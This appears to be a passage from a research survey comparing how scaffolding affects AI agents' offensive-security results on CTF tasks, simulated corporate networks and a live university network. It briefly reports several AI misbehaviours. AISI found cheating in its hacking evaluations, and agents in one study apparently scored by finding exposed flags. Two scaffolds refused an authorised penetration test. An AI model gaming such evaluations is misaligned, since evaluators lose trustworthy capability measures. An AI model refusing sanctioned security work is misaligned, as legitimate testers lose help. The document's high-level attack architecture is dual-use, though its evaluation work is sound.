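*H* is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other branches. *E* is the strength of the evidence, *C* is the share of the context window in use, and *S* is the success rate on that branch so far. When a branch scores above 0.6, the agent gathers more information, and when it scores below 0.3, the agent attacks. Between those values, the model decides which to do. If a branch stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops it.

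Deng and colleagues added the parts one after another, using GPT-5.2 each time.

| Version | XBOW challenges | Practice machines, of 13 | GOAD machines, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell and simple prompting | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Better tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Planner added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools gave the largest gain on the short XBOW tasks and none on GOAD, where only planning and memory helped. This fits the division of failures, but planning and memory each added only one machine. Deng and colleagues also added the parts in only one order, so the table can't show what planning would add without the better tools. Still, none of the four multi-step scaffolds they compared with their single agent, two of which were teams, compromised more than two of the five GOAD machines. A single agent can therefore get at least some of the benefits of planning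 and a clean context without sub-agents.

The planner changed how the agent responded to failure. On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a password and never switched to another method. PentestGPT v2 abandoned that approach after repeated failures and found a way around the login. On another machine, where the attack required an undocumented game protocol, the same rule led the agent to abandon the correct approach after three failed attempts. It couldn't distinguish an unfamiliar problem from a hopeless one.

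## Attacks across whole networks: Incalmo and the models that followed

Better tools alone didn't improve the results of Deng and colleagues' agent on GOAD, a network with only five target machines. A company network can have dozens. An outsider usually can't reach the valuable ones directly, so an attacker has to take over one machine, use it to reach the next, and continue from there.

The 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, followed this pattern. The attackers broke into two public web servers through a flaw disclosed two months earlier. One server held login details in plain text, which the attackers used to get into the database servers behind it and copy data from 48 databases.

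A CTF task usually ends with one flag on one machine. In an attack like the one on Equifax, the attacker has to keep track of which machines it controls, which logins it has found and what it can reach from where. It has to take steps in the right order, because it can't log in to the databases before finding the passwords. It also has to recover from mistakes and dead ends, because it can't see what is behind a machine it fails to take. If each step of a 32-step attack succeeds 95% of the time and there are no second tries, the whole attack succeeds only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time.

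### How agents failed with a plain shell

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The researchers designed ten of the layouts by hand, drawing on earlier research and on reports of real attacks, including the one on Equifax, and used a program to generate the other 30. The attacker's goal is to copy out important files in ten of the networks and to gain full control of important machines in the rest.

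The researchers first tried existing systems on the ten hand-designed networks, and almost all of them failed. PentestGPT, with a person typing in the commands it suggested, stopped after at most six commands. Caldera, an older attack program that doesn't use a language model, has more than 1,000 actions but often attacked its own machine. The best system was ExpertPromptShell, which gives a model a shell and a prompt written with a security expert from an AI company. Running Claude Sonnet 4, it copied data from one database on the Equifax network and some of the data on a chain-shaped network.

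Singer and colleagues then compared ExpertPromptShell's logs with working solutions. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of what it did was irrelevant to any attack that could succeed, such as guessing passwords or trying to exploit services that had no flaw. It also used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks. When it broke into a machine, it often reran the exploit for each further command instead of installing a program to receive commands, which becomes less reliable with every machine added to the chain.

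Raw output also filled the model's context. One run of 108 commands ended with a history of 54,000 tokens, and a single command had returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think this probably made it harder for the model to stick to a plan, though they didn't test the effect of context length separately.

### What Incalmo takes over from the model

Incalmo is a planner–executor scaffold. The planner is a language model that writes short Python functions built from five tasks: scan a network, search a machine for useful information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out. Singer and colleagues call the executors "task agents", but in the standard version they are ordinary code. If the model asks to move to a particular machine, for example, the code looks for a known flaw there, picks a matching exploit from a library and runs it.

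Three services support the planner and the executors:

- A database records the machines, services and logins found so far. The model can query it when it needs something, so the full record doesn't have to stay in its context.
- An attack-graph service uses that database to work out which routes to a target are open.
- A command server keeps a connection to every captured machine and passes orders to it.

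In a run on the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 scanned the public machines and chose to infect a web server that turned out to be a dead end. It then took over the other web server, searched it, found the logins and decided to attack the databases. The code found a route for the data out through a web server. Sonnet 4 made every choice, including leaving the dead end, but it never had to write an exploit or remember a password.

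### Results with and without Incalmo

Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one important file or machine in at least one of five attempts, each limited to 75 minutes. With Sonnet 4 in both scaffolds, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks and ExpertPromptShell on 3. The model, networks, number of attempts and time limit were the same, so this is a marginal uplift of 85 percentage points. Incalmo succeeded on all 3 networks where ExpertPromptShell did and on 34 others, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

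The threshold for success was low, but Incalmo also led by a wide margin on stricter measures. It succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, while ExpertPromptShell did so on none. Across the five attempts, Incalmo obtained every important asset on 9 networks and at least half of them on 21. ExpertPromptShell never obtained more than 24% of a network's important assets. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each in model fees.

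Some of Incalmo's remaining failures came from the planner. It sometimes stopped after obtaining a single asset, even though the attack-graph service could have supplied further routes. The three networks Incalmo never beat all required a second scan from inside the network, and the model's plans didn't seem to account for the possibility that a scan from a different place could find different machines.

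A small model with Incalmo did beat a larger one without it. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models on the ten hand-designed networks. The smaller models succeeded on nine of them, compared with two for the larger models in ExpertPromptShell. The nine seems to combine the results of several small models, which would give them more attempts, but each of the ten models succeeded on at least six networks by itself. Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the small models, copied all 25 databases on the Equifax network, where Sonnet 4 had managed a single file with a plain shell. (Singer and colleagues give the number of databases as 48 elsewhere in the paper.)

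With Incalmo, the best and worst of the ten models differed by only three networks. But all ten were closed models from major companies. Singer and colleagues also tried open models, but none produced meaningful results. DeepSeek and Llama 3 couldn't follow instructions or run shell commands correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo had likewise gained almost nothing from Naptime's tools.

### Which parts of Incalmo mattered

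Singer and colleagues replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. The models could still use the database and the attack graph. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Ready-made exploits were therefore not enough, because the models couldn't combine them into a complete attack. But this version did even worse than the plain shell, probably because the models couldn't improvise beyond the 19 actions. The result doesn't show how much the five tasks would add to an agent that also had a shell.

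Taking the database and the attack graph away from the planner reduced performance less. Incalmo then succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The paper's example compares GPT-4o mini without these services (three networks) to GPT-4o with them (eight), so some of the gap may come from the different models.

A third test replaced the ordinary code with language models. On three networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the planning and also carried out tasks, with up to ten interactions for each task. It failed on all three networks when it carried out all five kinds of task, but succeeded on all three when it handled only movement between machines and ordinary code did the rest. Sonnet 3.5 could do at least one of the difficult jobs, but its errors seem to have added up when it did all of them. The limit of ten interactions may also have contributed to the failures.

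These results also depend on how well Incalmo's library fits the networks. The same researchers built both, and every network contains flaws that were already public. Anthropic, which develops Claude and was a partner in the research, acknowledges that some of Incalmo's tools were made with these scenarios in mind and that threatening real networks would require new tools.

### Claude on the same networks without the toolkit

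Anthropic calls Incalmo a toolkit and has used it to track its own models' progress. In June 2025, it published tests in which six models attacked ten simulated networks. With Incalmo, they fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, the only success was Sonnet 3.5 copying a single file from the chain-shaped network.

Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude model for which Anthropic reported a different result. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic tested it on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks) with Carnegie Mellon University, where most of Incalmo's creators work. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit. On the Equifax network, it needed only a shell on Kali Linux.

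Anthropic gives the numbers behind this statement in a comparison of Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5. With only a shell, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts on the Equifax network, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. It couldn't make meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks tested, so it managed without Incalmo on at most four. Of these, only Equifax has a published success rate.

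The table puts together the published results for the Equifax network.

| Model | Plain shell | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | no data copied | all databases copied |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | no data copied | all databases copied |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | data from one database | all databases copied |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | success in 2 of 5 attempts | not in Anthropic's comparison |

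The results come from different tests, which may have used different prompts with the plain shell. It is also unclear how complete Sonnet 4.5's successes were. The passage Schneier quotes describes the model as able to copy all the simulated personal data, but Anthropic's comparison lists only "2+ database files" for the run it describes. By Singer and colleagues' looser standard, in which any important asset counts, Sonnet 4 had already succeeded on 3 of 40 networks with a shell. In these tests, Sonnet 4.5 made the toolkit unnecessary some of the time on a few networks, but no generation made it unnecessary on all of them.

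Anthropic's comparison does suggest that training gave Sonnet 4.5 knowledge that earlier models needed the scaffold to provide. With a shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for a long time, concluded that the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the application running on a web server, recalled the flaw that the real attackers had used in 2017, and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. In one of Singer and colleagues' logs, Sonnet 4 tried to exploit the same flaw but got the code wrong. Incalmo would have supplied that exploit from its library.

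Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 already had the necessary strategic reasoning, because it succeeded once Incalmo handled the details. But Incalmo may have supplied some of the strategy too. A planner that can choose from only five tasks, one of which is scanning a network, is unlikely to overlook scanning. The task names hint at what to do, much as a list of tool definitions did in the STRIATUM-CTF experiment.

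The Equifax network also made it easier for models to rely on memory, since its main flaw had been public for years and written about at length. A model can't remember a flaw published after its training data ends, but a scaffold's maintainers can add the new exploit to its library. Incalmo could therefore stay useful for recent flaws after models no longer need it for old ones, unless models become able to write exploits from a short description. None of these tests separates old flaws from recent ones.

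### "The Last Ones" and larger budgets

UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is a harder range. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports runs of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs.

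AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. That difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.37 on an exact test), but the later version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version had never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

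These results compare models rather than scaffolds. AISI's two posts give the budget for the range but don't describe the scaffold or report runs with a second one. AISI says it used a simple scaffold on its separate set of shorter hacking tasks, and that stronger scaffolds could raise the scores there. If every model on "The Last Ones" had the same scaffold, the rise from 16 to 22 steps came from the model. A scaffold like Incalmo might still take Opus 4.6 just as far, but the results don't show how much of the gap between the two models it would close.

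Models completed more steps on this range as their token limits rose, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. This makes comparisons with older models less certain, because AISI didn't give them all the same number of long runs. It ran Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, and it never gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4o more than 10 million.

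A scaffold can also reduce the number of tokens an attack needs. Singer and colleagues' most expensive Incalmo experiment used about 5.8 million tokens, nearly all of them input. The networks are too different for a direct comparison with AISI's 100 million, but a model needs fewer tokens when code carries out a task and returns a short result, because it doesn't have to read the output of every command or correct its own mistakes. An attacker might therefore be able to either write such code or pay for longer runs of a better model.

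Open models may reach this level some months after closed ones. According to a summary on AISI's website, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. By contrast, the open models in Singer and colleagues' tests gained nothing from Incalmo. In a July 2026 post on the same website, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The summary doesn't give the rate of cheating, so it is hard to know whether cheating affected the number of completed runs on the ranges.

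### What an undefended range leaves out

Singer and colleagues' networks and AISI's two ranges had no defenders to watch for intruders, block suspicious traffic or disconnect captured machines, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one. An attacker can't reset a real network, so one of the seven failed runs might have ended the attack there for good.

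Defenders could make a scaffold more or less valuable. At least 47% of what ExpertPromptShell did was irrelevant, which on a range wastes only time and tokens. On a monitored network, each pointless password guess could also alert defenders, so a scaffold that avoids such guesses would be worth more. But Incalmo is conspicuous too. It scans whole networks and installs software on the machines it captures, using code from the openly available Caldera project, which security products may well recognise. In one run with Haiku 3.5, it infected all 15 public web servers twice. Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo so that users can add quieter methods, but didn't test it against defences.

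Some newer tests include automated defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 known flaws. The study gave six AI systems the same prompts and budgets. Some systems altered their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines, and some found flaws the researchers hadn't known about. Software that blocks familiar attacks may therefore not stop an agent that can rewrite them. A security team that investigates alerts and responds is a different obstacle, and AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its own ranges.

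Real networks also differ from ranges in more than their defences. Many of their machines have no useful flaw, some of their software isn't covered by any exploit library, and nobody has checked beforehand that a route to the target exists. Incalmo failed when other researchers later tried it on a live university network.

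## The same model in different scaffolds on a live university network: ARTEMIS

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten human professionals, five existing scaffolds and their own new scaffold, ARTEMIS, on the computer-science network of a large university. Incalmo, one of the existing scaffolds, found nothing. GPT-5 ran in five of the six scaffolds, so the study shows how different scaffolds affected the same model on a working network with no planted flaws.

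### The network and the score

The testers had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets to search. Seven subnets are reachable from the public internet, and the other five require a VPN. The university scans for known flaws every month and sets deadlines for fixing them. Lin and colleagues gave each professional $2,000, a student-level account and a machine running Kali Linux, and asked for at least ten hours of work. The agents used the same kind of machine.

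A live network has no flags to recover, so Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding by its difficulty and its severity:

score = Σ (complexity + severity weight).

The weight is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. Complexity depends on the difficulty of detecting the flaw (*D*) and of exploiting it (*E*), each rated from 1 to 10. It equals *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw and *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed it.

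A server that still accepts its factory password, for example, is worth 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported some misconfigured DNS servers, a high-severity flaw with *D* = 2 and *E* = 7. It seems to have received 2 − 1.4 + 5 = 5.6 points for confirming the flaw, and would have received 14 for exploiting it. The formula favours technical skill over easy finds, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that penetration testers don't normally set priorities this way.

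### How ARTEMIS works

ARTEMIS is a planner–executor scaffold. It breaks the assignment into a long, nested to-do list. A supervisor then works through the list by starting sub-agents, reading their logs, sending them follow-up instructions and stopping them. Each sub-agent is a modified copy of Codex.

A separate module writes the instructions for each sub-agent, including which tools might help and which parts of the network are off limits. ARTEMIS creates a new specialist for each task, whereas HPTSA's manager had to choose from six prepared by its designers. ARTEMIS ran just under three sub-agents at once on average, and at most eight.

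When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the session, clears the context and starts a new session from the summary. This lets it keep working long after most agents would have stopped. Before each finding is submitted, another module checks that it is relevant, within the permitted network and new, then tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. If a finding fails, the supervisor gets an explanation.

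### GPT-5 in three scaffolds

The table shows the agents that found anything. CyAgent is the simple agent that came with Cybench.

| Scaffold | Model | Valid findings | Running time scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | several models | 9 of 11 | 10 hours | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 10 hours | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | under 20 minutes | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | just under 2 hours | 23.6 |
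| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | just under 2 hours | 19.4 |

Claude Code and MAPTA, an earlier multi-agent scaffold by David and Gervais, refused the task, so their scores of zero don't measure hacking ability. Incalmo stalled while exploring the network, and Lin and colleagues blame the scaffold's rigid set of tasks.

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. ARTEMIS got 28 of its points from the factory-default passwords on two Dell server-management systems. If it had missed one of them, it would have scored 39.2, almost the same as Codex. Its lead over CyAgent is less fragile, since it would still have scored 25.2 without either password.

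Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much these scores would change if the runs were repeated. When Deng and colleagues ran agents three times on their 13 practice machines, the results varied by about one machine. Results on the university network could easily vary more, because it has many flaws and each tester found only a few. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed. In less than 20 minutes, GPT-5 in Codex found an openly readable user directory that GPT-5 in ARTEMIS didn't report in ten hours.

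The size of the lead also depends on the scoring. If only severity counts, ARTEMIS beats Codex by 29 points to 26. The graders counted the two Dell passwords as two findings, while the multi-model version of ARTEMIS reported weak logins on several systems as one finding. They also rated outdated SSH servers critical when ARTEMIS reported them and medium when CyAgent did. These may have been different servers, but the difference in rating alone was worth 5 points.

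Lin and colleagues credit the checking module with greatly reducing false positives, but they didn't run ARTEMIS without it, and their results give the claim little support. Of the 11 findings that ARTEMIS submitted with GPT-5, four were invalid and one was a duplicate. In one false report, the agent mistook a server's "OK" response for a successful login, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Four of CyAgent's five findings with GPT-5 were valid even though it had no such module, but they were also simpler.

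### Twenty minutes against ten hours

ARTEMIS had at least 30 times as much time as Codex used. It also ran several sub-agents in parallel, so its ten hours may have included nearly 30 hours of agent work. Measuring marginal uplift requires giving both scaffolds the same budget, so the 14.6 points are not a clean measurement of it.

Lin and colleagues could reply that Codex stopped on its own, without being cut off. They let the other scaffolds run to completion because none could keep working for ten hours. If a scaffold is meant to turn a large budget into results, the ability to keep going is part of what it contributes.

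But a much simpler program could also have kept Codex going by restarting it each time it stopped and discarding duplicate findings. In the Princeton experiment, plain repetition did nearly as well as repetition with revised prompts. On a network where different testers find different flaws, fresh runs would probably find new ones too. Because the sub-agents are copies of Codex, comparing ARTEMIS with a repeatedly restarted Codex would show fairly directly what the supervisor, the generated instructions and the checks add. Lin and colleagues list tests of different architectures as future work.

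### Why the same model tied on Cybench

On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. The difference is probably a single task, since these percentages match 18 and 17 out of 37. Lin and colleagues attribute it to sampling variance. They had expected little gain because they think ARTEMIS improves planning and execution without adding to the model's knowledge of security.

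A supervisor has little to do in a single CTF task, because the agent knows where the target is and that it has a flaw, the whole attempt often fits in one context, and the flag shows when to stop. On a large network, the agent has to choose among thousands of machines, remember what it has already tried and decide when to stop searching. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites this open-endedness as a reason researchers have built fewer specialised agents for company networks than for gaining higher privileges on one machine.

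Searching a network also divides easily into separate jobs with short results, which suits sub-agents. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate while the supervisor continued. One of the best human testers noticed a vulnerable directory server and made a note to return to it, but didn't. According to Lin and colleagues, the other scaffolds mostly reported what a scanner would find and drifted from the larger goal.

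Running time alone could explain the same pattern. An agent that stops early loses no points on a task that ends with a flag, but it gives up a lot when more findings always earn more points. The Cybench comparison is also too small to rule out a useful gain. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −20 to +25 percentage points, although the true uncertainty is probably smaller because both scaffolds used the same tasks.

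The tie matters because AI developers use tests like Cybench to judge risk. Staff at Gray Swan, an AI security company, helped write the ARTEMIS study. The company's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* points out that Anthropic relied on Cybench, Incalmo and another benchmark, CyberGym, when it concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks. Gray Swan's concern is reasonable, since a test made of single tasks could miss the benefit of a scaffold that helps only with long searches. But ARTEMIS mostly found weak passwords, open file shares and poor settings, and those findings are far from evidence that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong.

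### The version with several models

The highest-scoring agent used Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents and switched its supervisor model between sessions, using Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o3 Pro. It scored 95.2, 42 points more than ARTEMIS with GPT-5. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of the three scaffolds that produced findings with GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attribute the 42-point gap to the strength of the models.

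This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Sonnet 4 scored only 4.2 points more than GPT-5 in CyAgent, and on Cybench it did worse than GPT-5 in the same scaffold. Nothing else in the study suggests that Sonnet 4 was a much better hacker. Changing the supervisor may have mattered more, because a new model can respond to the same summary with a different approach. Lin and colleagues switched supervisors to increase diversity, so the switching is part of the scaffold as well as a change of model. This version also cost more than three times as much to run, and some of the gap could be due to chance.

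For similar reasons, the 71.6-point gap between this version and CyAgent with Sonnet 4 can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. This version of ARTEMIS also had four other models helping to supervise it, and it had at least five times as long. The study doesn't include a run of ARTEMIS with Sonnet 4 in every role, which would have provided the missing comparison.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

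Lin and colleagues then asked why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that the professionals found. They gave ARTEMIS with GPT-5 up to two hours to find each of four such flaws at each of five hint levels. At the lowest level, they told it only which machine to examine.

| Flaw | High hints | Medium | Low | Informational | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spoofing | found | found | found | missed | missed |
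| SQL injection | found | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Stored cross-site scripting | found | missed | found | missed | missed |
| Open remote console | missed | found | missed | missed | found |

(The paper's text has the remote console found with high and medium hints, which doesn't match its table.)

ARTEMIS found every flaw at least once, so Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was recognising flaws rather than carrying out attacks. Similarly, GPT-4 exploited far more flaws in the one-day study when it had their descriptions. However, the table records only whether ARTEMIS found each flaw, not whether it exploited it, and a detailed hint might also help with the attack itself. Each cell is also a single run, so chance affects the results and may explain why ARTEMIS found the console when given the least information and missed it when given the most.

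The machine-only results complicate the argument that scaffolds help by organising a large search. ARTEMIS no longer had to search 8,000 machines, yet it still missed three of the four flaws. It often reported less serious problems on the right machine and moved on. At the informational level, for example, it submitted six other findings while looking for the SQL injection flaw. A supervisor that kept sub-agents on a machine for longer might have helped, or GPT-5 might not have recognised the flaw. Giving Codex the same hints would help show how much of the problem came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

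ARTEMIS was also limited because it couldn't use graphical interfaces well. Eight of the ten professionals found the remote console during the main test by opening a web page and taking control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS searched online for known flaws in the console software, reported two minor settings and overlooked the open access. Working from the command line helped it get into an old Dell system that wouldn't load in the professionals' browsers. Planning had little to do with either result, and Codex and CyAgent also work mainly from the command line.

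### The comparison with human testers

ARTEMIS using several models finished second overall, between professionals who scored 111.4 and 90.0. With GPT-5, it beat five of the ten professionals, one by only 0.2 points. Codex beat two, and neither version of CyAgent beat any. In a summary on Gray Swan's website, Lin and colleagues write that purpose-built agents can outperform 90% of human professionals.

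The agent outscored nine of the ten professionals, but ten is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and the agent always scored 95.2, the 95% confidence interval for the share of professionals it would beat would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The professionals were volunteers recruited through referrals and professional groups, and the top scorer had studied the public part of the network before receiving a test machine.

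The conditions also differed from ordinary work. Most penetration tests take one to two weeks, but the professionals had up to ten hours of active work within four days. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results provide little evidence about avoiding detection. The professionals were more accurate, and eight of them reported only valid findings.

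The models in the study are now old. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems available in April 2026 made hacking ability much more accessible than 2025 systems did, even to people without expertise. In an earlier study by their organisation, RAND, AI assistance gave participants no statistically significant benefit. An agent with a 2026 model would probably score higher on the university network, but the higher score wouldn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

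### Related tests from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the comparison on a live network with 2026 models. The nearest tests use practice targets.

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in three general coding agents on the 104 XBOW web challenges, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge. They ran each agent through the whole set twice.

| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
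|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex's first-pass lead over each of the others is statistically significant, so the choice of scaffold mattered even among agents with no special features for hacking. But much of the lead came from spending more. Two passes with OpenCode or Pi cost slightly less than one with Codex and solved 67 and 65 challenges respectively, compared with Codex's 70. Restarting Codex might also close some of its gap with ARTEMIS.

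Dhakal and colleagues' repeated runs also show how little a single run can establish. Pi's two passes differed by 12 challenges. Codex solved 70 both times, but 22 challenges were solved in only one pass. Adding security-specific instructions to Codex didn't improve its observed score. This is only weak evidence against ARTEMIS's generated instructions being the main source of its lead, because ARTEMIS writes different instructions for each task and the XBOW challenges are much shorter.

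Dhakal and colleagues also compared plain Codex with published results for MAPTA and PentestGPT v2, matching the models as closely as they could. They conclude that specialised scaffolds can help, but that repeated runs of a plain agent match or exceed some of the published scores.

Dos Santos (2026) measured a much larger uplift in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*. He tested NeuroSploit, a scaffold with 22 specialised agents for attacking Windows company networks, on GOAD, the five-machine practice network that Deng and colleagues used. With NeuroSploit, nine models covered 96% to 100% of the attack techniques he looked for. He ran only three of those models without it, all versions of Claude Opus, and they covered 21% to 54% using a shell and the same security programs. Each figure is a median of three runs, with the network reset between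 runs.

Dos Santos was testing his own tool, and its agents cover the kinds of weakness that GOAD's designers planted. A scaffold with a specialist for each technique will almost certainly try them all, whereas a model with a shell may stop looking once it has found a way in. High coverage helps a defender who wants to fix every flaw, but an attacker may need only one working route, so the difference in coverage probably overstates how much the scaffold would help in a real attack.

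## Five scaffolds around one model: the Cybench comparison of 2026

In May 2026, Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, ran one language model in five scaffolds on 33 of Cybench's 40 tasks. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues conclude in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* that a combination of scaffolds beats any single one. Their results are fairly good evidence that the choice of scaffold mattered for this model, but much weaker evidence for combining them.

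All five scaffolds ran alias2-mini, Alias's own model, with the same time limit on each task. Three of them, Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe, are general coding agents from other companies. Alias built the other two. CAI is a security framework with a small, fixed set of tools, and GCAI is a much smaller program that was automatically tuned on Cybench tasks. Before each run, the researchers' software deleted any flag it found in the target's files, so that agents couldn't succeed by finding one there by accident.

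| Scaffold | Solved, of 33 | Cost | Cost per solve | Hours | Commands run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 (45.5%) | $5,122 | $341 | 26.8 | 8,370 |
| Codex | 15 (45.5%) | $1,713 | $114 | 18.4 | 3,437 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 (30.3%) | $970 | $97 | 21.9 | 3,114 |
| GCAI | 10 (30.3%) | $1,279 | $128 | 30.4 | 9,734 |
| CAI | 7 (21.2%) | $727 | $104 | 15.9 | 386 |

Claude Code and Codex each solved nine tasks that CAI missed, and each missed one that CAI solved. An exact paired test gives *p* = 0.02 for each comparison, but this slightly overstates the evidence because the comparisons were chosen to set the highest scorers of the five scaffolds against the lowest. Claude Code and Codex also each solved every task that GCAI solved, plus five more (*p* = 0.06).

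Claude Code cost three times as much as Codex for the same number of solves because it used three times as many tokens. It took in about a billion input tokens, compared with 339 million for Codex. On one reverse-engineering task that no scaffold solved, Claude Code used 18.2 million input tokens over 219 turns, while Codex used 5.3 million over 144. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's longer replies in Claude Code, since everything the model writes becomes input on the next turn.

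### Claims that don't match the tables

The paper says that four of the scaffolds had solve rates within five percentage points of each other, but their rates in its main table range from 21.2% to 45.5%. It also says that CAI led on cost per solve by an order of magnitude, but in the table CAI's $104 is close to Codex's $114 and higher than Mistral Vibe's $97.

Both claims do fit some figures in the appendix, where the same four scaffolds solve 17 to 20 tasks each and CAI spends only $118 on 19 solves. The paper labels its task-by-task results "post-fix anti-cheat", so these appendix figures are probably left over from runs before the researchers fixed their protections against cheating. If so, CAI's score fell from 19 to 7 after the fix, and the number of tasks solved by at least one of the four fell from 29 to 17. The earlier runs may then have measured how easily each scaffold came across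 exposed flags, the problem Milner and colleagues found on InterCode-CTF. The solve counts in the main table are the ones to use because they match the task-by-task list.

### Unequal limits

Only the time limit was the same for every scaffold. CAI stopped after 100 turns or $10, while GCAI could take 300 turns and then start again until time ran out. CAI ran about 12 commands per task, compared with about 250 for Claude Code. CAI's low score may come partly from its small budget, so the eight-task gap isn't a clean measure of how much scaffolding adds.

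The cost figures add to the doubt. With a limit of $10 per run, 33 runs should cost no more than about $330, but the main table lists $727 for CAI. Either some tasks took more than one run, the limit did not hold, or the costs were miscounted.

A larger budget didn't guarantee a better score. Codex matched Claude Code at a third of the cost, and GCAI solved no more than Mistral Vibe, though it ran more commands and took longer. The researchers could have raised CAI's limits and run it again to settle whether a larger budget would have improved its score.

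### Overlap between the scaffolds

To see whether the scaffolds solved different tasks, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared the lists of tasks each one solved. They left out Mistral Vibe, which they tested separately.

| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All four | 4 |
| Claude Code, Codex and GCAI | 6 |
| Claude Code, Codex and CAI | 2 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 2 |
| Claude Code only | 1 |
| Codex only | 1 |
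| CAI only | 1 |
| None of the four | 16 |

Claude Code, Codex, CAI and GCAI together solved 17 tasks, two more than either leader alone. Claude Code and Codex account for 16 of these, CAI adds one, and GCAI adds none. Mistral Vibe solved one task that the other four missed, which brings the total to 18.

Combining four scaffolds also gives the model four chances at each task. Running Codex four times would probably have solved some additional tasks too, but the researchers acknowledge that they ran each scaffold only once. Claude Code and Codex both solved 14 of the 16 tasks that either solved, or 88%. When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex twice with GPT-5 on the XBOW challenges, both runs solved only 59 of the 81 that either solved, or 73%. The model and tasks were different, but two runs of one scaffold can differ by more than Claude Code and Codex did here.

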